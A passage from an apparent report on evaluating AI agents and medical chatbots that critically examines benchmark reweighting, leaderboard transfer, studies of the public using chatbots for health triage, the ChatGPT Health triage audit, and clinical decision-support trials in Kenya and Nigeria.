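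These scores probably understate how reliably models answer everyday questions, because the researchers kept a question as the starting point for a family only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Two of those models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the selection may also have slightly favoured OpenAI's later models, including Astra.

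Faisal reports that human raters also missed some questions, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt. That figure should be compared with the models' single-attempt scores, not with family pass^4, which requires 16 correct answers.

The exam tests models in single exchanges without tools, so it can expose a weakness in an application's underlying model but can't replace an audit of the application. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. They would matter much more to an airline whose agent assesses photographs of damaged luggage than to one whose agent handles only text.

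### Matching the mix of requests

An average score depends on how often each kind of task appears in the test. If an auditor knows how often each kind occurs in use, the auditor can reweight the score:

score in use = Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here sᵢ is the agent's success rate on tasks of kind i, and wᵢ is that kind's share of real requests. Suppose an airline tests two agents on 300 separate tasks and then considers a night when a storm cancels many flights:

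| Kind of request | Share of test | Share on storm night | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date changes | 60% | 20% | 95% | 90% |
| Refunds | 30% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Storm rebookings | 10% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| **Average with test mix** | | | **85%** | **84%** |
| **Average with storm mix** | | | **59%** | **70%** |

Agent C is slightly ahead on the test but would do much worse during the storm, even though neither agent has changed. A clinic could use the same calculation to adjust the results of the Kenyan vignette study to its own mix of patients.

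Reweighting makes the estimate less precise when the test has few cases of a common request. Only 30 of the 300 tasks are storm rebookings, but they now determine most of the score. Agent C's margin of error grows from under 4 points to about 11. The agents solved 12 and 18 of the storm tasks, a difference that could be due to chance, so the airline should test more storm rebookings before choosing. It also needs examples of every kind of request that matters, because reweighting can't correct for a kind that is missing from the test.

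### Ranking agents by how well their results transfer

Predictive validity is how well a test result forecasts results under other conditions, especially in real use. Most leaderboards rank agents by their average score on one set of tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes that leaderboards also account for how well an agent's rank holds under new conditions.

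Their examples come from AssetOpsBench, in which agents help maintain industrial equipment. The mildest new condition is a random set of scenarios that the developers held back from the original ranking. A harder one uses a different type of equipment, such as hydraulic pumps when the original ranking used chillers. For the hardest, the researchers would reword the original scenarios, rename machines, express dates differently or add irrelevant details.

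They suggest combining the results in one score:

PV = α × average score − β × variation in rank − γ × variation in scores

The variation in rank is the standard deviation of the agent's rank across the new conditions, and the variation in scores is their spread across individual scenarios. The formula as written has a flaw. An agent that ranked second on the original scenarios and ninth under all three new conditions would incur no penalty for variation in rank, because its rank was the same under all three. The formula and its weights are provisional.

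The most direct evidence in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* comes from a competition with 149 teams. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) compared teams' ranks on a public leaderboard with their ranks on hidden scenarios. For the 13 teams compared on carrying out tasks, the rank correlation was −0.13, and Patel and colleagues concluded that public rank does not predict robustness on hidden scenarios. Thirteen teams are too few to support that conclusion, since the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* treats the result as only suggestive.

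For the 20 teams compared on planning, the correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.87. The public ranking partly held on the hidden scenarios, but scores there were 11.3 points lower on average. A buyer could make some use of such a ranking to choose between agents, but would need the success rate to decide how many staff to keep, and the public success rate did not hold. The public test also did not separate the teams well, because the 20 teams had only eight different scores.

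The proposal also cites correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 between rankings on six agent benchmarks. These are harder to interpret, because an agent can be good at one kind of work and bad at another even if both tests are sound.

The authors say they would give up their position if certain predictions failed. For example, they expect the correlation between old and new rankings to be below 0.85 for at least two of the three kinds of new condition. They also expect an agent from the original top three to leave the top five in at least 10% of random splits of the scenarios. But small samples could produce both results by chance. Two nearly equal agents will often swap places on a new set of scenarios even if nothing about the work has changed. Repeating the comparison on large random sets would show how much reordering to expect from chance alone.

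The study is still a plan. It would start with a pilot of three agent designs. If the rankings on original and held-back scenarios correlate above 0.95 for all three, the plan is to weaken the study's claim. If the correlation is between 0.65 and 0.95, the plan is to run the full study, and if it is below 0.65, to run a smaller one.

Even the full study would compare agents only on versions of the same benchmark. There are no data on whether higher-ranked agents raise fewer false alarms or whether operators overrule them less often.

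## Medical chatbots tested alone, with simulated patients and with the public

*CARE-Bench* (2026), which tests how chatbots advise patients, cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. What they decide afterwards matters most, but most tests record only what the chatbot writes. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured both on the same cases.

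### The same ten cases in every test

Three doctors wrote ten short cases about people who fall ill in everyday life and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The five levels were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. The researchers combined these lists into an answer key.

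They then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two cases, choosing a level of care for each and naming the conditions behind the choice. Each group produced 600 responses. A response counted as naming a relevant condition if anything in it matched the answer key.

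The researchers also gave the models the full text of each case and asked them the same two questions directly. In a third test, GPT-4o played the patient and consulted each model as the participants had.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the whole case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
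| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing care, and were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If 34.5% of chatbot users named one, the control group's rate would be about 48%.

The fall from models alone to people using them is about 60 points for conditions but only 12 for the choice of care. One reason is that the models alone were not very good at choosing care. GPT-4o was right 64.7% of the time and Llama 3 48.8%, while guessing among five options would give 20%. The scoring may also exaggerate the fall for conditions, because any match counts and a model that lists five possibilities has more chances than a participant, who named 1.33 on average. The choice of care doesn't have this problem because everyone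 picks one option. It is also more relevant to safety, because doctors can still find a brain haemorrhage in someone who goes to the emergency department thinking they have a migraine.

### Where the right answer dropped out

A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, or about 69% on average. The models named one in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. This suggests that about 26 points of the 60-point drop occurred before the model had named a relevant condition, and about 34 afterwards.

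Much of the first loss came from information that users left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

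Doctors ask about symptoms rather than rely on patients to know which ones matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the doctors had already reached the eventual diagnosis after reading the referral letter and asking about the patient's history. A chatbot that waits for the user to volunteer the facts misses much of this information.

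The second loss occurred when users chose which suggestions to keep. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The choice was also hard because the models made about two wrong suggestions for every correct one.

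### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. From MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, they took 236 questions about the conditions in the ten cases. They compared the three models' scores on these questions with their users' results in each case, which gave 30 comparisons for each measure. The models' scores were higher than the users' success at naming conditions in all 30, and higher than their success at choosing care in 26. In several comparisons, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

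The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so they were a poor guide to which cases would cause trouble. A test that is always too optimistic can still be useful if it provides that information. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and includes the right answer among the options, so it doesn't test either of the steps at which users went wrong. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test of medical consultations, attributes most of the models' measured accuracy to their use of the answer choices. Chance may also have weakened the correlation in Bean and colleagues' comparison. Only six of the exam questions were about tinnitus, so a single answer could move that score by 17 percentage points.

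Simulated patients should in principle provide a better test than questioning the chatbot alone, because they have to hold a conversation. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, to describe the symptoms in plain language and not to make anything up. They ran ten conversations for each model and case. Like simulated customers, the simulated patients were more successful on average than people. Their results also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

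To see whether simulated patients at least found the same cases hard, the researchers fitted a line for each model:

people's success on a case = a + b × simulated patients' success on that case

If b is 1, a case on which simulated patients score ten points higher is one on which people also tend to score ten points higher. If b is 0, the simulated scores are no help in predicting the human ones. The estimates of b, with their 95% margins of error, were:

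| Model | Choice of care | Relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulated patients' results for conditions gave no indication of where people would struggle. Bean and colleagues also call the relationship for the choice of care weak, but 0.33 is less bad than it looks. The simulated scores for care were nearly always 0% or 100%, so b is roughly the difference in people's success between the cases that simulated patients got right and those they got wrong. With GPT-4o, people chose the right care about 33 points more often in the cases that simulated patients got right, though with ten cases the true difference could be anywhere from 8 to 58 points. A developer could use this to look for difficult cases, but not to estimate how often people would choose correctly.

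Simulated patients are better suited to comparing interviewers, since every interviewer can face the same patient. In *MedRoundsQA*, resident physicians and language models questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The residents reached the right diagnosis in 48% of cases and the models in 27%. This is evidence that the models were worse at a doctor's job, but the test doesn't cover the patient's own decision.

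### Older models, healthy participants and ten cases

There are three main objections to applying Bean and colleagues' results to today's chatbots. The most obvious is that the data date from August to October 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5, tested alone on 150 respiratory questions, recommended exactly the reference level of care in 77.3%. It recommended less urgent care than the reference in 4.7% of all the questions and in 8% of the 50 high-risk ones. The questions and the scale differ from Bean and colleagues', so the 77.3% can't be compared with their 56.3%. Users still have a better chance of choosing the right care when a model gives better advice, but greater medical knowledge helps less when a user leaves out the decisive symptom and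 the model doesn't ask about it.

Another objection is that the participants weren't ill. They received £2.25 to imagine symptoms they had read about. A sick person has more reason to take care and can answer follow-up questions from experience, but may be frightened and has no written description that already puts the important symptoms into words. These differences could push the results either way. Lack of effort is not a good explanation for the comparison with the control group, though, because those participants weren't ill either and earned the same fee.

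Finally, 600 responses per group sounds like a lot, but they cover only ten cases, all of them common conditions. The formula for effective sample size shows how much this could matter. With 60 responses per case, and supposing a modest correlation of 0.1 between responses to the same case,

n_eff = 600 / (1 + 59 × 0.1) ≈ 87

The margin of error on a success rate of 34.5% would then be about 10 points instead of 4. That is small compared with a fall of 60 points, but it matters more for forecasting the success rate on other illnesses, especially rare ones, which the study did not include.

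### Newer models with real patients

Google researchers have since tested newer chatbots with people who had real symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of an agent built on Gemini. In one version the user led the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. The other four asked follow-up questions to draw out more information.

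For 517 participants who had reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, doctors checked whether that diagnosis was among the agent's top five. Combined accuracy was 77.5% for the two versions with standard medical questions and 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions. On average, the four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate than the version led by the user. The agent's lists were more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, but those doctors could not ask their own questions.

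These results suggest that a chatbot can recover much of the information that users fail to volunteer. They don't show whether users would choose correctly from the chatbot's suggestions, because Breda and colleagues scored the agent's list and not the user's decision. A list of five also gives users even more to choose from than the average of 2.21 suggestions in the earlier study.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE, a medical chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and in its top three in 75%. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. But the clinic's staff had already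 ruled out emergencies, and every patient had an appointment. The study therefore did not test decisions about whether to seek care and how urgently, which Bean and colleagues' participants found hard.

Cotte and colleagues studied that decision with a different tool, an AI symptom-assessment platform. According to the summary in Cheng (2026), *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, they followed patients' intentions and the care they actually sought after using the platform. The patients became less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately. This is the right kind of outcome to measure, but success with a dedicated platform is only indirect evidence about general-purpose chatbots.

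So the gap has probably narrowed when the chatbot leads the interview. It is still unclear whether people with a current chatbot choose better care than people without one. Repeating Bean and colleagues' experiment with newer models and more cases would be the most direct way to find out.

### The audit of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature for consumers, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began an independent audit without human users (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by changing the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the message included a remark such as a friend's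 reassurance. This produced 960 responses.

The answers used a four-letter scale: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24–48 hours and D for going to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the doctors' answer key. This result drew the most attention. ChatGPT Health also recommended too much care in 64.8% of responses to cases that patients could have monitored at home.

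The 51.6% is 33 of 64 responses, and these came from only two illnesses. One was an asthma attack. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The audit's supplement breaks down the under-triage by illness and includes four textbook emergencies that the researchers added later:

| Emergency | With findings such as lab results | Symptoms and history only |
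|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Without the asthma cases, the rate would be 5 of 32, or 16%, and with all six illnesses it would be 33 of 192, or 17%. The rate among the emergencies that people bring to ChatGPT Health depends on how common each kind is, so none of these figures measures it. One reviewer pointed out in the published peer reviews that the 16 variations had mostly made little difference, so the researchers had not really tested the system 960 times.

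The same reviewer found the prompts unlike anything a real patient would write. Each prompt told ChatGPT Health to choose one letter, to use only the information in the message and to answer even if it would normally ask a question. The reviewer suggested allowing open-ended answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the fixed format because it made scoring unambiguous, listed it as a limitation and confirmed that they had not tried other prompts. OpenAI told Pulse, a news site for health professionals, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

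Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that ChatGPT Health is unlikely to perform better in real use, because consumers describe their symptoms less completely than a vignette does. Their own data give some reason to doubt this, since it under-triaged ketoacidosis five times when it had the laboratory results and never when it had only the symptoms. When it had the laboratory results, it tended to treat the reassuring ones as a reason to wait. Less information therefore does not always lead to worse advice, and in real use the chatbot can also ask for missing details.

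Another finding of the audit depends much less on the scale, because no judge had to interpret an answer to establish it. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis line to users who mention suicidal thoughts. For one such patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, and in none when the message also contained normal test results. Across 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, it appeared for only four.

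### One case in two answer formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the 60 vignettes through six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used only the basic variant of each vignette, without the added remarks and obstacles. They changed the wording of the message, the form of the answer or both, but kept the medical facts the same. Two language models judged which letter each free-text answer matched.

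| Message and answer | All 60 vignettes: within the accepted range | Four emergency vignettes: under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six points, but the rate of missed emergencies rose from 17% in the first format to 50% in the third. An auditor could therefore have reported either rate for the same models and the same illnesses.

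The ketoacidosis vignette without laboratory results shows how this happens. A 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes has felt very thirsty today and has been urinating a lot. He is slightly nauseated and his stomach hurts a little, but he can keep down small sips of water. The answer key lists D, the emergency department.

When the models had to reply with a single letter, they chose D in all 12 runs. When they could write freely, they consistently told the patient that this looked like ketoacidosis and that he should check his glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't check them. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it. One judge gave a D to 3 of the 12 free-text answers, and the other gave a D to 6. Each judge gave the remaining answers a C, which counted as under-triage.

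The letter measures which option a model picks when it can't ask a question or attach a condition. The free-text score depends on both the advice a patient would read in a first reply and the judge's rule for reducing that advice to a letter. A different rule would have produced a different score. If the judge had asked where this patient would end up by following the advice, the same answer would have passed. He has ketoacidosis, so his readings should be high, and the advice sends him to hospital if they are high or if he can't check them.

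That rule may be too generous, because it assumes the patient takes the reading and acts on it. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study often did not use a correct suggestion when making their own decision. An auditor could test this assumption by showing the free-text answer to people with diabetes, letting only some of them check their readings, and recording where each would go.

Free text can also raise a model's score. In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote their own asthma case and gave it to each model 25 times in each format. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended it every time in free text. GPT-5.2 was correct 4 times with letters and 25 times in free text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were correct every time in both formats. The researchers first concluded that natural conversation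 "rescues" triage, but withdrew that as a general claim after the larger study suggested the opposite.

In the version of the audit's own asthma case without test results, the models mostly chose answers below D, whatever the format. The doctor who checked a sample of the answers did not agree that D was the only right answer for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. If that doctor is right, part of the 51.6% failure rate reflects a disputed answer key, since the two asthma vignettes account for 28 of the 33 failures.

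Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models, not ChatGPT Health, so their replication does not rule out under-triage by that product. The original audit's data also show one under-triaged response out of four on the basic variants of the four emergency vignettes. Because the models generated new answers for each format, the researchers can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. They propose a test in which the model may ask questions and receives replies written in advance. For the man with diabetes, the script would supply his glucose and ketone readings when the model asked for them, and the auditor would score the advice that followed.

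## Clinical assistants judged by experts and by patients' outcomes

Some medical applications advise clinicians instead of patients. The clinician examines the patient and types notes, and the software comments on them. A trained person therefore decides what to report and which advice to follow, whereas patients who consult a chatbot themselves often leave out a decisive symptom. An auditor can judge such a tool by the clinician's work or by the patient's health, and the two judgments may differ.

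For a child with a cough, a process measure might record whether the clinician recognised pneumonia and prescribed the right dose, while an outcome measure might record whether the child was hospitalised. Process measures are more sensitive, because a clinician can make a mistake at any visit but few children come to serious harm. But they are weak evidence about children's health when most would recover whatever the clinician did.

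Researchers can rarely watch patient visits, so they usually ask experts to read the records, which can improve while care stays the same. Suppose clinicians ask 80 of every 100 patients about drug allergies but record the answer for only 50. An expert reading the notes counts 50 omissions. If software reminds the clinicians to record the answer and they do so for 70 patients, the omissions fall to 30, a 40% reduction in counted errors, even though the clinicians ask the same questions as before.

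### Physicians rate the records

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and work without a doctor present. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient record whenever the clinician finishes a section of it. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one offers optional advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can ignore the advice.

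Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used it. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results cover seven weeks in March and April 2025, after a month in which clinicians got used to the tool. The error rates below follow from the reported reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error:

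| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

By this standard, about half of visits included a treatment error even with the tool. Yet when Penda phoned patients eight days later, only about 4% of those it reached said they were not feeling better. Most of the errors the panel counted evidently did not keep patients ill for a week.

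The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of raters scored between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement tends to hide a difference between groups, so it can't explain the result, but a shared preference for fuller notes could. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The largest reduction in errors was in history and examination, where a clinician can most easily do something without writing it down.

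This objection applies less to prescriptions because the record contains the order itself. The panel found fewer inappropriate medications in the group with the tool, which is better evidence that care changed. But the treatment score also covered patient education and follow-up instructions, which a clinician may give aloud and never record.

Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the records. GPT-4.1 found 21.5% fewer treatment errors with the tool, whereas the physicians found 12.7% fewer. The researchers suggest that the difference may be due to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less informative once people work towards it. Clinicians with AI Consult had already revised their notes until a language model stopped flagging problems. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians slightly more often than the physicians agreed with each other, so an auditor who checked only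 that agreement would have missed the problem.

Patients' reports were inconclusive. In the group with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily produce. Penda had no answer from about 60% of patients. Another outcome, whether patients sought care elsewhere, may have been misleading. Patients given inappropriate medication were less likely to do so (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate medication), perhaps because they had received the drugs they wanted. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

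### The randomised trial

A second study at Penda made patients' outcomes the main test. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial, in which clinicians, not individual patients, were randomly assigned to the two groups. Between April and July 2025, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients treated by 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

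Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group each patient was in. Two physicians from a panel of six family physicians then judged each reported problem. Treatment failure meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. The panel also rated 2,000 of the records.

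| Measure | Better with the tool if | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rate the diagnosis as appropriate | above 1 | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Experts rate the treatment plan as appropriate | above 1 | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |
| Experts rate the notes as comprehensive | above 1 | 1.68 (1.24–2.27) |
| Correct antibiotic use for fever | above 1 | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
| New diagnosis of hypertension | above 1 | 0.85 (0.67–1.08) |
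| Treatment failure within 14 days | below 1 | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |

The experts clearly preferred the records written with the tool. They may have been responding partly to text the software had written, since clinicians could copy its suggestions into their notes. Antibiotic use and new diagnoses depend less on how well a clinician writes, and neither improved measurably. But the antibiotic result comes from only 315 patients and doesn't rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

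Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds ratio of 0.77 nevertheless favours the tool because it adjusts for differences between clinics and between clinicians. The mix of clinics differed between the two groups, with Zimmerman supplying 23% of patients with the tool and 9% of those without it, and Pipeline supplying 2% and 13%. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was.

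The adjustment is reasonable, but a result that changes direction because of it is weak evidence of benefit. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Readers would not guess from this adjusted estimate that the group with the tool had slightly more failures before adjustment. That group also lost more patients to follow-up (61 compared with 29), which could matter because each group had only about 100 failures.

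### What a 2% failure rate can hide

The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. This is a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians may ignore. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

n = D × 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The number 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. D allows for the fact that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, and the researchers assumed a value of 1.5. With p₁ at 2%, the formula gives:

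| Failure rate with the tool | Failures avoided per 1,000 patients | Chance that this trial would detect it | Patients needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 10 | about 90% | 7,000 |
| 1.5% | 5 | about 32% | 32,000 |
| 1.74% | 2.6 | about 12% | 128,000 |

The last row is based on an assumed 13% fall in failures, the same as the fall in treatment errors in the earlier study. The trial had about a one-in-eight chance of detecting an effect of that size. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

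The trial therefore provides evidence against a large benefit but hardly any against a small one. The tool's estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients, and the paper concludes that any benefit is probably modest. The trial provides even less evidence about rare harms. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions in the group with the tool and 17 in the other, and the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94.

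### The same patients, seen in person and on paper

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 21 community health workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The study avoided waiting for rare outcomes by having a physician also examine every patient. A health worker interviewed each patient, drafted a care plan, and revised it after a language model commented on the draft. The physician then saw the patient independently and provided the actual treatment, so neither version of the worker's plan affected the patient's care.

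The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients whose age, sex and symptoms made them eligible. Once those results were in, the physician compared the worker's two plans without knowing which one followed the model's advice. A software error kept the plans in the same order during the first weeks, so the ratings come from 450 later patients. Some other results cover all 660.

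The advice led workers to change their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%, and after 95% of visits they said it had helped them provide better care. But the physicians saw little difference. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the advice changed that rate by −0.9 percentage points, with an interval from about −4 to +2. The rate of missing medications fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but the workers also ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless.

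The laboratory results were also mixed. Workers ordered fewer malaria tests for patients who didn't have malaria, but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. The advice led them to add 27 anaemia tests, only one of which was positive. Of the 49 patients who had anaemia, the original plans included a test for 4 and the revised plans for 5. The physicians' plans included a test for only 4, so they were an imperfect standard.

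Academic physicians at a university and teaching hospital in Kano then reviewed the plans for 59 of these patients on paper. The researchers had chosen patients for whom the on-site physician saw serious potential harm in the original plan or a large difference between the two plans. The 59 are therefore not typical, but both sets of judges rated the same plans:

| Rating of the 59 patients' plans | Academic reviewers | On-site physicians |
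|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change after the advice (95% interval) | −16 points (−24 to −7) | −4 points (−13 to +6) |
| Revised plan less harmful, minus original less harmful | +25 points | −7 points |

One group found a clear improvement and the other did not, but that alone doesn't show that the groups differed. If their ratings are independent, the 12-point difference in the effect on errors has a margin of error of about 13 points. The evidence that they differed is stronger on which plan would do less harm, where the difference is about 32 points and the margin about 27.

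### How a review on paper can mislead

Someone reading a patient's record can check whether the plan fits the recorded symptoms, but not whether the health worker recorded the right ones. Suppose a worker writes that a patient has had a fever for two days but never asks whether urinating hurts. The model suggests a malaria test, and the worker adds it to the plan. The plan now fits the record better, and a reader would probably give it a higher score. But a physician who had heard about pain when urinating would know that the patient needed a urine test.

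To test how much missing information mattered, Abaluck and colleagues replaced the symptoms and findings in each worker's note with those the physician had recorded, then asked the model for advice again. More of its suggestions about laboratory tests agreed with the physician's plan, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the worker's plan further from the physician's. Poor notes were therefore only part of the problem, unless the physicians' notes also left out important facts.

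Missing information also doesn't fully explain the academics' preference, because they could read the on-site physician's notes and the laboratory results. The researchers' manual review suggests that much of the disagreement came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model often drew attention to their blood pressure, although it was instructed to treat hypertension as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease. The academics gave more credit for this extra care than the on-site physicians did. The academics may have known more about the long-term risk of stroke and heart disease, or the on-site physicians may have doubted that a patient who had come about a painful leg would keep taking blood pressure tablets.

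The on-site physicians are probably better judges if the audit concerns the patient's present complaint. If it concerns health over the next ten years, the academics could be better, provided that patients follow the treatment. The panel in the 2025 Kenyan study was in a weaker position than either group because it had only the treating clinician's own record.

### Why better plans may not produce better outcomes

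The simplest explanation is that AI Consult improves notes and does little for care. The Nigerian results make this plausible, as does the trial's failure to find better prescribing or more diagnoses of hypertension. Clinicians with the tool did spend slightly less of their patients' money on antibiotics, by about $0.15 per patient, while the model cost $0.04. That suggests a real change in prescribing, but the researchers added this analysis after seeing the data. The Nigerian study also tested a different tool, and the health workers using it knew that their plans would never be carried out. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues add in their 2025 slides, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, that these health workers were better trained than average.

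The outcome measure may instead be too coarse. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that go away on their own, so even much better reasoning may barely change outcomes. Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose. The tool flagged the baby's fast heart rate, and Njeri heard a murmur that led to a diagnosis of congenital heart disease. If Njeri had missed the murmur and the cold had cleared up within two weeks, the trial would probably have recorded a success.

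One case can't show how often this happens. A measure that misses such benefits would also miss harms that take months to appear, so its coarseness alone isn't a reason to believe the tool helps.

The benefit may also depend on what clinicians do with the advice. During the first month of the 2025 study, treatment errors fell by only 4%, and the uncertainty interval included no effect. Penda then coached the clinicians, praised those who used the tool well and showed each of them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors reached 13%. But Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable, so the coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

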